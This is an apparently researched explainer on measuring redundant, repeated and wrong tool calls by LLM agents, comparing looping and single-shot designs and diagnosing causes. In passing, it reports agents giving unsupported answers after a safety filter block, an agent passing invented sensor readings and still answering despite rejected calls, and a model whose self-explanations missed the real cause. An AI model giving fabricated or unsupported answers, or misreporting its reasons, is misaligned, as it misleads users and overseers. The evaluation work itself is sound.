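The score for repeated pairs is *LAMMI-Pathology*'s redundancy rate. It divides the number of pairs of similar calls to the same tool by the number of possible pairs, which for seven calls is 7 × 6 / 2 = 21. The published formula restricts the pairs to *i* < *j* only in the denominator. A program that followed it literally would count the pair of steps 3 and 4 twice in the numerator, so a tester should state that each pair counts once.

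The rate of repeated pairs is hard to compare between short and long runs because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of calls. If the agent had added 13 useful calls to different tools, exact repeats would make up 2 of its 20 calls (10%) but only 2 of its 190 pairs (about 1%). A call repeated many times has a large effect on the rate, since ten identical calls form 45 pairs.

A low redundancy rate can also mean that an agent does too little. On one set of pathology tasks, an agent built on the model InternVL3.5 had a redundancy rate of 0.008, the lowest in the comparison. Its set-based F1 for choosing tools was also the lowest, at 0.031.

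The ratio of calls to reference calls has the same problem. An agent that stops after counting the cells scores 3/4, which looks efficient, but the user gets no table. Ye and colleagues count repeats twice and correct for this problem by adding the share of the required evidence that the agent never obtained. A run with no calls and no evidence is then penalized as much as one that used its whole budget.

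Some published measures combine different kinds of waste. *Capability-Aligned Hierarchical Learning for Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026) reports a "redundant call ratio" of 1.51% for its trained agent and 11.89% for a competing agent. The ratio counts "repeated or unnecessary" calls together, so a developer can't use it to tell whether the competing agent got stuck or chose irrelevant tools. In the invented trace, such a ratio would equal the share of removable calls, 3/7.

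### How the measures can disagree

Chen, Singh and colleagues report the "loop rate", the share of runs with at least one repeated call. Agents can rank differently by loop rate than by the share of calls that are repeats.

Suppose two agents each handle ten requests, and every request needs nine calls. On each request, Agent P makes the nine calls and repeats one of them once. Agent Q handles nine requests perfectly. On the tenth, it makes the nine calls and then repeats the last one until it reaches a cap of 30 calls.

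| Measure | Agent P | Agent Q | Agent with less repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with any repeat | 100% | 10% | Q |
| Repeats per call, averaged by run | 10% | 7% | Q |
| Repeats among all calls | 10% | 19% | P |
| Repeated pairs, averaged by run | 0.02 | 0.05 | P |
| Calls over reference, averaged by run | 1.11 | 1.23 | P |

P is the better choice for a user who pays for every call or who minds an occasional run that never ends, although it looks far worse when measured by the share of runs with any repeat. That share is more useful when even one repeat does harm, for example when the tool sends a message to a customer.

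The share of runs with a repeat also rises with run length. If every call had an independent 5% chance of being a repeat, 40% of ten-call runs and 79% of thirty-call runs would contain at least one. Comparisons therefore need to use the same tasks, and it helps to report both the share of runs with repeats and the number of repeats in each of those runs.

### A perfect selection score with many repeats

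An agent can select tools well and still repeat calls. Yu, Ma and colleagues tested Jev, a fast model that picks from a list of options without writing reasoning. They first gave it 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, each with two to four tools and the option of calling none, and it chose correctly every time.

They then had Jev play three kinds of text-based game, with at most 100 actions per task.

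| Tasks | Tasks with repeated steps | Of these, failed | Repeated steps among all steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 44 of 134 | 30 | 28% |
| Finding objects with a map | 64 of 100 | 61 | 84% |
| Cooking | 51 of 100 | 44 | 68% |

These numbers leave out the first two times Jev took an action in a given state, so a stricter rule would have counted more repeats. The three rows are not fully comparable, because the program restarted its count in the household tasks whenever the agent confirmed something new. Failed runs carry the most weight in the last column because they often lasted the full 100 steps. In the map tasks, 5,360 of the 6,100 steps in failed runs were repeats.

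The first test required one choice per request, so Jev couldn't repeat anything. Jev also didn't have to write arguments or handle results. A high score for selection accuracy on single requests is no evidence about repetition in long runs, or vice versa.

### How many calls could an agent do without?

Rules can find repeated calls, but not a call like step 3, which measured the cells when the user wanted a count. *ET-Agent* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) defines a redundant call as one that adds no useful information for solving the problem, and uses GPT-4o to identify such calls. Ye and colleagues took a similar approach on a larger scale, with more detailed categories.

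The 221 traces came from two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. The agents were answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that often requires several web searches, calculations or files. A third model, Qwen3.8-27B, examined every call and labelled it removable if it could be deleted or merged into a neighbouring call.

Of the 221 traces, 183 (82.8%) contained at least one removable call, and these averaged 5.7 removable calls each. Across all traces, 68.0% of calls were removable. The larger model did only slightly better than the smaller one, with removable calls in 80.2% of its traces compared with 85.7%.

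Ye and colleagues grouped the waste into three forms. A trace could contain more than one.

| Form of waste | Traces, out of 183 | Wrong answers in those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Calls that add nothing new | 166 (90.7%) | 42.2% |
| Repeated calls | 116 (63.4%) | 68.1% |
| Evidence gaps | 76 (41.5%) | 73.7% |

Calls that add nothing new include irrelevant searches, further checks of a fact the agent has already confirmed, and small calls that could have been combined into one. An evidence gap is a useful clue that the agent saw but did not follow up. In one trace, a link to the right data table appeared in the results of six searches, but the agent never opened it. The agent made 20 calls, only five of which helped, and ran out of calls before answering.

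A search that rules out a plausible source looks unnecessary once someone knows the answer, so the 68.0% figure doesn't mean that a better agent could have known in advance to skip two-thirds of its calls. This kind of hindsight is likely in a later round of labelling, because the judge saw the correct answer and the whole trace.

### Checking the judge

Ye and colleagues compared their judge with the rule for near-duplicates on 7,964 calls from other GAIA runs. The rule flagged 1,307 calls, of which the judge labelled 96.9% pointless retries and 99.8% removable.

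This is good evidence that the judge recognises obvious repeats, but it doesn't validate the judge's other labels. The comparison covers only calls that the rule had flagged, so a judge that labelled every call removable would have agreed with the rule 100% of the time. The other 6,657 calls include all the irrelevant searches and excessive checks, for which there is no rule to compare the judge with. Most of the 68.0% could therefore be wrong without affecting the 96.9% agreement.

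Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, checked their judge in another way. They define a call's usefulness as the difference it makes to the chance of success:

usefulness of call *i* = P(success | calls 1 to *i*) − P(success | calls 1 to *i* − 1)

The agent's *tool efficiency* is the share of its calls that have a positive value. If the four reference calls in the invented trace are the useful ones, the agent's efficiency is 4/7. A tester could estimate both probabilities by letting the agent continue many times from just before and just after each call. Because that requires many runs, Iskandar and Gamez had GPT-5.4 judge whether the difference between the probabilities was positive.

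They tested the judge on 25 software faults by removing whole tools. It had rated most searches of the program's logs as useful and most searches of the developers' chat and task lists as useless. Removing the chat and task lists left the number of solved faults almost unchanged. Removing the logs as well reduced the number from 9 to 6 for GPT-5.3-Codex and from 9 to 5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The results are in the expected direction, but differences of three or four faults are small. The results also give little evidence about individual calls. With all the tools available, the judge rejected 27 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 79 log searches, and removing the whole log tool can't show whether those were the right 27 to reject.

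A more direct test is to delete one call at a time and run the rest of the trace again. In the invented trace, the program would still produce the correct table without steps 3 and 4. The tester has to leave each removable call out while testing the next, because the user needs either step 6 or step 7 but not both. Testing each call separately would give four removable calls instead of three.

Replaying a trace also fails to show when the model needed a call for information. If the agent had called `list_scans` to find out which scan to load, the replay would work without that call, because the recorded `load_image` call already contains the number 7. To test whether a call that only fetches information was needed, either the agent has to continue on its own after the call is deleted, or people have to judge.

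*Skill Coverage* (2026), which used a model to label how agents' traces related to their instructions, describes a sensible order for such checks. Two people first label the same sample independently to test whether the definition is clear enough for them to agree. The model then labels that sample. The researchers freeze the prompt and use it on everything else only after the model's labels match the people's well enough. For removable calls, the sample should include calls that the judge labeled necessary, calls it labeled as repeats, and calls it marked removable for other reasons.

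### Do repeats cause wrong answers?

In Ye and colleagues' traces, 68.1% of runs with repeated calls ended in a wrong answer, but this is a correlation, and a hard question can make an agent both repeat itself and fail. An agent that can't find the answer also has more time to repeat calls than one that finds it quickly. For evidence gaps, the link partly follows from the definition, since an agent that ignores the clue it needs will usually get the answer wrong. The three error rates describe overlapping groups of traces, so their differences don't measure the separate effect of each form.

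Experiments that reduce repetition give better evidence, and their results are mixed. Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the CodeGym runs in which it repeated a call with the same result, and 68% of the others. Chen, Singh and colleagues then trained it to avoid such repeats, which lowered the share of runs containing them from 57.3% to 6.1%. If the repeats had caused the whole 17-point gap, success should have risen by about 9 points, but it rose only from 25.1% to 25.9%. Success rose more for the larger Qwen3-32B, from 37.7% to 44.8%, although the training may have changed more than how often it repeated calls.

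In the map tasks, Yu, Ma and colleagues replaced each repeated action with Jev's next-best choice. Repeated steps fell from 5,462 to 42, and success rose from 39% to 62%, evidently because the repeats had been using up steps that Jev needed. When the researchers instead let a language model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, take over for up to two actions after each sign of a loop, success reached 97%, even though 282 repeated steps remained.

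## Comparing a single-shot agent with a looping agent

A single-shot agent never returns tool results to its model, so the model can't repeat a call in response to one. Its repeat rate will therefore usually be low, however well or badly it uses tools. A tester who compares it with a looping agent has to separate the effects of the model's choices from those of the agent's design.

### What each design can and cannot do

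Suppose a single-shot agent misreads the request about scan 7 the same way the looping agent did in the invented trace. It plans `load_image`, `denoise`, `measure_area` and `export_table`, and the harness runs the plan as written. The user gets a file of cell areas with no count.

| Score | Single-shot agent | Looping agent |
|---|---|---|
| Precision by call | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/7 = 0.57 |
| Recall by call | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
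| F1 by call | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Exact repeats per call | 0/4 = 0 | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Correct table | No | Yes |

The single-shot agent has a slightly higher F1 and no repeats, but only the looping agent gave the user what they asked for.

A single-shot agent has a low repeat rate partly because it can't retry a failed call, check again whether a slow job has finished, or correct a wrong choice after seeing the result. It can still write the same call twice in one plan.

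A looping agent can correct its mistakes, but it may not do so. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) measured how often models correct a faulty call on tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. The researchers collected 191 partial runs that contained a faulty call and had two versions of a model take the next action in each. The original version corrected the call 27.2% of the time, while a version trained further by trial and error corrected it 41.4% of the time.

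The harness can matter as much as the model. *Harness-Bench* (2026) describes one model trying to recover a calibration certificate in two looping harnesses, Goose and OpenCode. In Goose, the model identified two errors it had made, using the wrong image tool and an incomplete file name, then repeated both in its next calls. It scored 0 in Goose and 0.92 in OpenCode. The researchers picked cases in which Goose scored 0 and OpenCode at least 0.80, so the example doesn't show how common such differences are.

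Some calls by a looping agent are not responses to earlier results. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) found that o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to make one call per step, while GPT-4o could make several at once. *EmailBench* (2026) points out that calls issued together cannot show how a model responds to feedback. Two identical calls in one response are a planning error that either kind of agent could make, whereas identical calls in successive responses mean the model repeated the call after it had the chance to read the first result.

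### An experiment that changed only the timing

Otani and colleagues compared a looping agent with a full-plan agent and kept almost everything else the same. They used questions that an agent can answer by looking up facts.

| Questions | Source of the facts | Number of tasks | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | Part of Wikidata | 929 | 27 |
| GrailQA, WebQSP and GraphQ | Freebase | 1,115 | 7 |
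| Multi-question HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 1,000 | 2 |

Wikidata and Freebase are large databases of facts. Each HotpotQA task contained one to five questions. One task was to find which occupation two people shared and what year the founder of a record label was born. The agent had one tool for searching Wikipedia and another for making comparisons and simple inferences.

The researchers tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B and Gemini-3-Flash. The two agents' instructions differed mainly in one phrase, which told the model to generate either the entire plan or one action at a time. Both agents received the same tool descriptions and the same ten worked examples, chosen for their similarity to the question. Each could make up to 30 calls and retry up to eight times after failures. The researchers ran every combination three times, and a language model judged the answers.

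The full-plan agent replanned after a failed call (in the database tasks, one that returned no valid result), so it was not strictly single-shot. The experiment therefore compares an agent that looks at every result with one that looks only after a failure. An agent that never looks at results might repeat fewer calls and answer fewer questions.

### Which models repeated calls

The table shows the percentage of tasks with at least one exact repeat. The first number in each cell is for the full-plan agent and the second for the looping agent.

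| Model | KQA Pro | GrailQA | WebQSP | GraphQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.1 / 10.0 | 1.9 / 29.3 | 0.6 / 5.5 | 0.0 / 35.8 | 5.9 / 45.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.7 / 3.2 | 0.3 / 3.0 | 0.2 / 1.0 | 0.3 / 3.1 | 6.3 / 39.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 1.3 / 2.1 | 0.7 / 1.1 | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.8 / 1.4 | 0.6 / 0.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.8 / 1.6 | 2.6 / 2.2 | 0.6 / 0.6 | 1.6 / 1.1 | 1.5 / 0.4 |

Seeing each result when looping gave all four models more opportunities to repeat calls, but only two did so often. Gemini-3-Flash repeated calls far more often when looping on every set of questions, and GPT-5-mini did so mainly on HotpotQA. GPT-4.1-mini's rates barely changed. Qwen3-235B repeated calls slightly less often when looping on four of the five sets and equally often on the fifth.

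Otani and colleagues then weakened the search tool by letting it read only the best-matching paragraph instead of the top ten, so that more searches would fail. Gemini-3-Flash repeated a call in 66.9% of HotpotQA tasks when looping and in 13.9% when planning in full. The gap grew from 40 to 53 percentage points, although the full-plan agent's rate more than doubled.

In one of these runs, the looping agent tried to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and producer. Its first search and two reworded searches failed, and its fourth search was identical to the third.

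### Why planning ahead might reduce repeats

Otani and colleagues offer two conjectures about why the full-plan agent repeated itself less. First, its model makes new choices only after a failure, so it has fewer chances to retry a call without thinking ahead. Second, after a failure it must write a plan that reaches the final answer, which may lead it to change its approach.

The first reason, that the single-shot agent has fewer chances to choose, doesn't fit the reported repeats, which mostly followed failed or empty calls. After a failure, the harness prompts both agents for the next step and gives both the full history. Having fewer chances to choose can therefore reduce only the repeats that follow successful calls.

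The second reason could explain the difference after failures. A tester could check this with a looping agent that writes a full plan at every step but carries out only the first call. Planning is probably responsible if this agent repeats calls as rarely as the full-plan agent, but not if it repeats them as often as the ordinary looping agent.

### How many tokens planning ahead saved

The looping agent used between 1.3 and 4.7 times as many input tokens as the full-plan agent. The harness resends the tool descriptions and examples at every step, so the difference was largest on KQA Pro, which had the most tools. There, Gemini-3-Flash used an average of 77,867 input tokens per question when looping and 16,409 when planning in full.

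The difference in price may be smaller, because many providers charge less for text the model has recently processed. In their study of the fast decision model Jev, Yu, Ma and colleagues paid $0.30 per million new input tokens for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and $0.006 per million repeated ones.

The effect on output tokens is less clear. Otani and colleagues write that planning ahead reduced output tokens for both GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, because these models reason at length before each response. Their figures support this only for GPT-5-mini, which wrote 1.4 to 2.2 times as much when looping. Gemini-3-Flash wrote less when looping on all five sets, as did the other two models. The counts may leave out Gemini's reasoning, which would also explain why they are so much lower than GPT-5-mini's.

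### Were the two agents equally accurate?

Otani and colleagues conclude that the two agents were about equally accurate, and found no statistical evidence of an advantage for looping. This fits most of their results, since the agents' accuracy differed by less than three percentage points in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. The table shows the other five.

| Model and questions | Full plan | Looping | Change with looping |
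|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, HotpotQA | 51.7% | 61.5% | +9.8 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini, HotpotQA | 57.2% | 60.4% | +3.2 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash, KQA Pro | 90.8% | 87.0% | −3.8 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GrailQA | 84.5% | 69.1% | −15.4 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash, GraphQ | 74.9% | 57.7% | −17.2 points |

The researchers' statistical model contradicts the stronger claim. It estimates the effect of looping after adjusting for each question's *depth*, the length of its longest chain of dependent calls, and its *breadth*, the average number of calls that could run in parallel. They fitted it 12 times, once for each language model on KQA Pro, on the three Freebase sets combined, and on HotpotQA. Looping was significantly better in three of these fits and significantly worse in three. For Qwen3-235B on HotpotQA, the coefficient was 0.458, which means that looping raised the odds of a correct answer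 by about 58% (e^0.458 ≈ 1.58) on a question of average depth and breadth.

The other six cases don't prove that the agents were equal, because a test can also miss a real difference. To show that two agents are equally accurate, a tester would choose the largest difference that doesn't matter, such as two points, and check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies between −2 and +2 points.

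One possible reason for Qwen3-235B's gain is that the full-plan agent looked at its results only after a failure. If a search returned a plausible but wrong answer, the harness carried on with the plan. A looping agent could have noticed the problem and searched again.

The results give little evidence that looping helps most with complicated questions. Of 24 estimates of how looping's effect changed with depth or breadth, seven were significant, and in six of those, looping did worse as the questions became more complex.

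Repeat rates also predicted lost accuracy poorly. Gemini-3-Flash repeated calls most often on HotpotQA, where looping lowered its accuracy by only 2.6 points. GPT-5-mini's repeat rate on HotpotQA rose from 6.3% to 39.5%, while its accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

All these questions have definite answers in sources that don't change during a run. Otani and colleagues expect looping to remain useful when an agent has to explore or its surroundings are unpredictable.

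### When looping makes up for missing information

In *LogDx-CI*, Oin (2026) studied a task in which the first piece of information is often inadequate. When an automatic check of new software fails, it leaves a log of up to 200,000 lines. Oin had models diagnose failures from 35 such logs, using both the full logs and versions shortened by 10 different methods.

In the single-shot condition, three models each read the shortened log and answered once. Their average scores ranged from 0.249 to 0.670 depending on the method, a spread of 0.42. In the looping condition, Claude Sonnet 4.6 started from the same shortened log but could also search and read the original over up to five turns. Oin reports that the spread fell to 0.059, but the published scores range from 0.688 to 0.749, a spread of 0.061.

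This is a sevenfold reduction, but it doesn't isolate the effect of looping. The single-shot models had no tools and couldn't see the original log, so the looping agent had more information as well as more turns. The single-shot models also made no tool calls, so they have no selection accuracy or repeat rate to compare.

The published gains from looping may also reflect differences between models, because they compare Claude Sonnet 4.6 as an agent with the average of three single-shot models, two of them smaller. For six of the methods, the table compares Sonnet 4.6 as an agent with Sonnet 4.6 as a single-shot model.

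| Text the model started with | One response, no tools | Looping, with tools | Calls per log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short extract made by RTK, a log-shortening program | 0.262 | 0.689 | 2.60 |
| Whole log | 0.368 | 0.688 | 1.68 |
| Last 200 lines | 0.624 | 0.710 | 0.69 |
| Summary by GPT-5-mini | 0.686 | 0.749 | 0.37 |
| Summary by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.704 | 0.690 | 0.71 |
| Lines that mention errors, or the last 200 if there are too many | 0.730 | 0.735 | 1.00 |

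Tools and extra turns helped a lot when the starting text was poor and hardly at all when it was good. With the Haiku summary, the published gain of 0.058 becomes a loss of 0.014. Differences this small mean little with 35 logs, but the large gains at the top of the table are clear. The agent also made about seven times as many calls when it started from the RTK extract as when it started from the GPT-5-mini summary. Those extra calls were useful, though they would have looked wasteful from the call count alone.

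### Looping agents also differ from each other

The results of *AgentArch* (2025) show why the prompt matters in a comparison, although the paper has no single-shot agent. Six models handled 60 time-off requests and 60 customer enquiries. Some agents used the models' built-in function calling, and others used ReAct, a prompting style in which the model writes a thought before each action.

The study's repetition rate counts only consecutive identical calls, so it misses a repeat that follows a different call. The table shows this rate for customer enquiries when one agent had all 31 tools, the full history and two extra tools for writing down its reasoning.

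| Model | ReAct | Function calling |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 46.5% | 4.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.2% | 88.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22.8% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 3.2% | 6.0% |
| o3-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4.1-mini's rate was ten times as high with ReAct as with function calling, while Llama's was much higher with function calling. A tester who compared a ReAct agent with a single-shot agent that used function calling could mistake these differences for an effect of timing. With the ReAct prompt, the model could also list several actions at once and was instructed to predict their results, so these agents may sometimes have planned ahead.

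Some of the rates look unreliable. With function calling, o3-mini's rate on customer enquiries was 0% in two single-agent setups and 100% in two others that differed only slightly, although its success rate stayed between 1% and 2%. A tester who saw such a jump should read some of the traces before trusting either number.

*AgentLoop* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents built with AutoGen and LangGraph. The agents queried the model about equally often on one set of workflows, but the researchers classed 49.8% of AutoGen's model calls as "low-gain", compared with 16.4% of LangGraph's. The label covers repeated output and any request in which an agent used a tool and still got the answer wrong, so these percentages don't measure repetition alone.

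### A fair comparison

A tester who wants to measure the effect of timing can use this procedure:

1. Build three agents in one harness: a strict single-shot agent, a full-plan agent with replanning, and a looping agent. Without the first, the comparison can't show what an agent does when it never sees a result. If the request needs a written answer, each agent's model should write it from the results with its tools switched off.
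2. Give all three the same model version, tool menu, worked examples and starting state. Change only the instructions about when to plan. The ReAct prompt in *ToolMATH* (2026) forbids calling a tool twice with the same arguments, so comparing that agent with one that lacked the rule would partly measure the rule.
3. Set the same call cap for all three, and limit tokens per run instead of per response. A single-shot agent has to fit its whole plan into one response, so a limit that suits single calls could cut the plan off.
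4. Run each request several times with each agent and compare the agents request by request.
5. Score the first choice separately. Before the first result arrives, all three agents know only the request and the menu, so a difference at this point can't come from feedback.
6. Count the model's planning and checking as part of the cost but not as tool calls. *Prefix Executability* (2026) follows this rule in its comparison of four agents, two of which must take account of a plan as they work.
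7. Count every tool call, including calls inside a program that the model writes.

How calls are counted can change the measured repeat rate considerably. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 the same office tasks with different ways of using tools. When the models called tools directly, 16.2% of their calls were exact repeats, compared with 3.8% when they wrote short programs that called the tools. But the researchers counted each program as one call and ignored the calls inside it, so a program that made the same call ten times would have added no repeats. Counting a single-shot agent's whole plan as one call would hide repeats in the same way.

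Repeats need more than one rate. Suppose each agent handles 100 requests, with no more than one repeat in any run.

| Measure | Single-shot | Full plan with replanning | Looping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 400 | 500 | 800 |
| Runs with an exact repeat | 2% | 10% | 40% |
| Exact repeats per call | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| Failed calls after which the model chose again | None | 50 | 200 |
| Share of those choices that repeated the failed call | Not applicable | 10/50 = 20% | 40/200 = 20% |

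The looping agent has the highest repeat rate both per run and per call. But after a failed call, its model was no more likely to repeat the call than the model in the full-plan agent. It made more repeats because more of its calls failed, so the tester should find out why they failed. The single-shot agent has no rate in the last row because its model never had the chance to repeat a failed call, and entering 0% would wrongly suggest that it had.

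## Finding out why a call was wrong or repeated

Counting wrong and repeated calls doesn't show why they happened. An agent may call `measure_area` instead of `count_objects` because it misread the request or because it confused the two tools. The trace can look the same in both cases, but the fixes differ. A tester can tell such causes apart by finding the first wrong decision, changing one thing that should remove the suspected cause, and running the request again.

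### Start with the first wrong decision

One early mistake can produce many later ones. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) therefore examined 170 failed runs in two stages. Annotators first marked every error in a trace, including those the agent recovered from. They then picked the earliest error it did not recover from and assigned that error one of nine causes.

In one of these runs, an agent wrongly assumed that it had downloaded a PDF and planned its later work around the file. A safety filter blocked the agent at step 51, and the agent then gave an unsupported answer. The researchers' automatic diagnosis attributed the failure to the filter, although the run had gone wrong long before. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) applies the same principle to repetition. If an agent keeps using a flawed strategy, the paper's judge should attribute the failure to the step where the strategy first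 appeared.

A run that succeeds but wastes calls has no unrecovered error. In the invented trace, the user still gets the right table, so the tester starts from the first wrong or removable call, which is step 3. The full procedure is:

1. Check the log for cut-off responses, dropped calls and automatic retries, since the model did not choose these.
2. Mark every wrong, repeated or removable call.
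3. Go to the earliest one and list what the model had at that point: the request, the tool menu and the results so far.
4. Write down the most likely cause and at least one other that would produce the same call.
5. Change one thing that would remove the suspected cause, and run the request several times with and without the change.
6. Repeat from step 3 for any marked call that this cause does not explain.

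Reading traces is slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 20 to 24 minutes on each trace, or 62.5 hours in total. They were consistent, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on 30 traces.

Language models are cheaper but much less reliable at this. On failed customer-service runs, GPT-5 picked the same step as the annotators 30% of the time, and 43% when it also had a list of the rules the agent had broken. The most common cause in those runs, at 33%, was a request that lacked necessary information. Barke and colleagues reported results by cause for two versions of their judge, and neither version ever identified this cause correctly.

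### Change one thing and add a control

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a diagnosis by restoring the software to its state just before a chosen step. They replace the agent's action with a different one and let the same agent continue five times. They also replay the original action five times, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second attempt without any help. The effect of the change is

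success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

If the agent succeeds in four of five runs with the new action and one of five with the original, the change raises the success rate by 60 percentage points. A tester investigating repeated calls can subtract repeat rates in the same way, and change a tool's result or description instead of the agent's action.

A change that works does not always identify the original mistake because, as Canale and Soulis point out, it may come at a later step than the earliest cause.

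Even changes irrelevant to the task can affect how many unneeded calls a model makes. Yin (2026), in *Redundant Checks Before Action*, gave a DeepSeek model a simulated door and a list showing which key would open it. The model could open the door at once or first call a tool that only repeated what the list said. It made this check in 14 of 48 runs. When a short exchange about penguins came before the same request, it made the check in none of 48. In a later experiment, it checked before opening in 9 of 12 runs when the checking tool was at the top of the menu and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was at the top.

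A tester who adds a clarifying sentence to a request should also try an irrelevant sentence of similar length in its place. If both reduce repeated calls equally, the clarification probably isn't the reason.

Asking the agent to explain itself cannot replace such a test. Yin asked for explanations after four of the runs in the menu experiment and got eight replies. In them, the agent mentioned caution or the information in the list, but never the order of the tools.

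### Seven possible causes

The table lists seven common causes, with a sign of each and a change that would test it.

| Suspected cause | Sign in the trace | Change that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread request | The calls would suit a different request | State the goal outright |
| Confusion between similar tools | The model states the right goal but picks a neighbouring tool | Clarify the two tools' descriptions |
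| Invented argument | A value in the call has no source in the request or earlier results | Supply the missing value |
| Uninformative error | The agent repeats a call after a message such as "request failed" | Name the fault in the message |
| Partial result taken for a complete one | The agent answers from a shortened result, or repeats the call to get the rest | Label the result as partial |
| Lost track of hidden state | The agent reads the wrong item or fetches something it already has | Show the current item, or what the agent has already done |
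| Failure to recognise completion | Calls continue after all the required results exist | Tell the agent that the work is complete |

One call can fit several rows. For example, the second `measure_area` call in the invented trace could have come from a misread request, a confusing tool description or a result that looked incomplete.

### When the agent misreads the request

*FAMA* (2026), a study of agents in customer service, describes a typical misreading in which the user wants to exchange an item but the agent processes a return. The call is wrong even though the tool works properly and the arguments may be valid.

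In the invented trace, the agent takes "count" as a question about size. This explains the wrong tool at step 3, but it doesn't fully explain the repeat at step 4, because the list of areas already answers a question about size.

The rest of the request may explain the repeated call. The user also wants a table, and `measure_area` returns areas without the table that `export_table` needs, so the result looks inadequate. An agent that still treats the request as one for sizes has little reason to try a different tool, so it calls `measure_area` again and gets the same result. It stops repeating the call only when it reconsiders the goal and calls `count_objects` at step 5.

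There are at least two other explanations. The agent may have wanted a count all along and confused the tools, or it may have been confirming a result it already had, which Ye and colleagues include among their forms of waste. To separate misreading from confusion, the tester can replace "count its cells" with "report how many cells it contains" and, in a separate set of runs, clarify the tool descriptions. Everything else stays the same. Suppose that 40 runs of each version give these results:

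| Request | Tool descriptions | Runs that call `measure_area` | Runs that repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 20 | 12 |
| Original plus an irrelevant sentence | Original | 19 | 11 |
| Goal stated outright | Original | 3 | 1 |
| Original | Clarified | 18 | 11 |

These results would suggest that the agent misread the goal, since stating the goal prevented most of the wrong calls and clarifying the tools hardly helped. The opposite pattern would suggest that the agent confused the tools with each other.

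However, an agent that never calls `measure_area` can't repeat it, so the fall from 12 repeats to 1 would not prove that the wrong goal made the areas look inadequate. To test this part of the explanation, the tester restores the run to the moment after step 3, when the agent already has the areas. The tester then continues some runs unchanged, adds an irrelevant sentence to others, and adds "The user wants the number of cells." to the rest. If repeats fall only in the last group, the wrong goal was keeping the agent on the wrong tool.

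The tester can also explicitly ask for cell areas and an exported table. An agent that repeats `measure_area` after this request has understood what was asked, so the tool's result is a more likely cause.

### How strong is the evidence that misreading causes repeats?

There is good evidence that unclear requests lead to wrong calls, but only weak and indirect evidence that they lead to repeats.

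The closest controlled experiment is by Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AM-Bench*. For each of 48 tasks, they wrote one clear version and six with ambiguous or missing information. In one task, a request for a line count became a request for a suitable summary. They ran every version three times with each of 20 combinations of model and harness.

When the goal was ambiguous, the share of runs with calls that served a different goal rose from 4.9% to 72.8% for one combination, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. But across all 20 combinations, the average number of turns rose by only 8%, from 7.22 to 7.81. If wrong goals usually led to long loops, the increase should have been larger. Ambiguity about which data or other context to use raised the average more, to 10.00 turns.

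These averages may hide some repetition. Agents that asked a clarifying question received no reply, so their runs could end early and offset longer runs in the average. Huang and colleagues also did not count repeats, and an agent can use extra turns to look at new sources. The agent in the invented trace misreads a fairly clear request, which is different from choosing among several reasonable readings of an ambiguous one.

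*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that agents succeeded more consistently when researchers rewrote the instructions to make the criteria for success explicit. This supports rewording instructions to reduce failures, but it doesn't show whether the agents made fewer repeated calls.

Other causes are also better documented than misreading the request. Barke and colleagues attributed 15% of failed customer-service runs, 9% of failed web and file tasks, and none of the 42 failures in cloud-service incidents to a misunderstood goal. They attributed 21%, 34% and 33%, respectively, to misinterpreted tool results. In Otani and colleagues' experiments, agents often repeated searches that had failed or returned nothing, which can happen even when the agent understands the request.

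### Similar tools and invented arguments

Confusion between tools is more likely when the model's text before the call describes the right goal. GPT-5.4's preference for a general order-lookup tool over narrower ones, described earlier, could be an example. The tester should clarify the tool descriptions and keep both tools available. Removing `measure_area` would prevent the wrong call whatever its cause, so it wouldn't show whether the agent had confused the tools or misread the request.

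To find invented arguments, the tester checks whether each value in a call came from the request, an earlier result or a documented default. A value that came from none of these may be invented. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes an earlier study in which models that lacked a required value tended to make up a plausible one instead of asking the user. If the agent uses the right value once the tester supplies it, the missing information probably caused the error.

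In the welding study, o4-mini passed invented sensor readings to a tool that takes no arguments. In one audited run, it did this in seven of its eight calls to the tool. The harness rejected all seven with an explicit error, and the model still gave an answer. Supplying a value wouldn't have helped, because the tool couldn't accept one. The tester could instead change how the tool takes its input, for example by having it accept a weld number.

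### Unclear errors and partial results

An agent may repeat a call because the error message doesn't explain what went wrong. To test this, the tester can replace "request failed" with "image B does not exist" and compare the agent's next calls. After a timeout, the tester can have the agent check whether the first attempt worked before it retries. If the agent stops retrying when it learns that the action succeeded, uncertainty about the outcome was probably causing the retries.

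*MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) describes a way to study an agent's decision to try again. The researchers found runs in which an agent had repeated an ineffective action and checked by hand that the software was not at fault. They then gave models the history up to that point, in some cases after six repetitions, and scored each model's next action. A tester could use the same history twice, changing only the error message.

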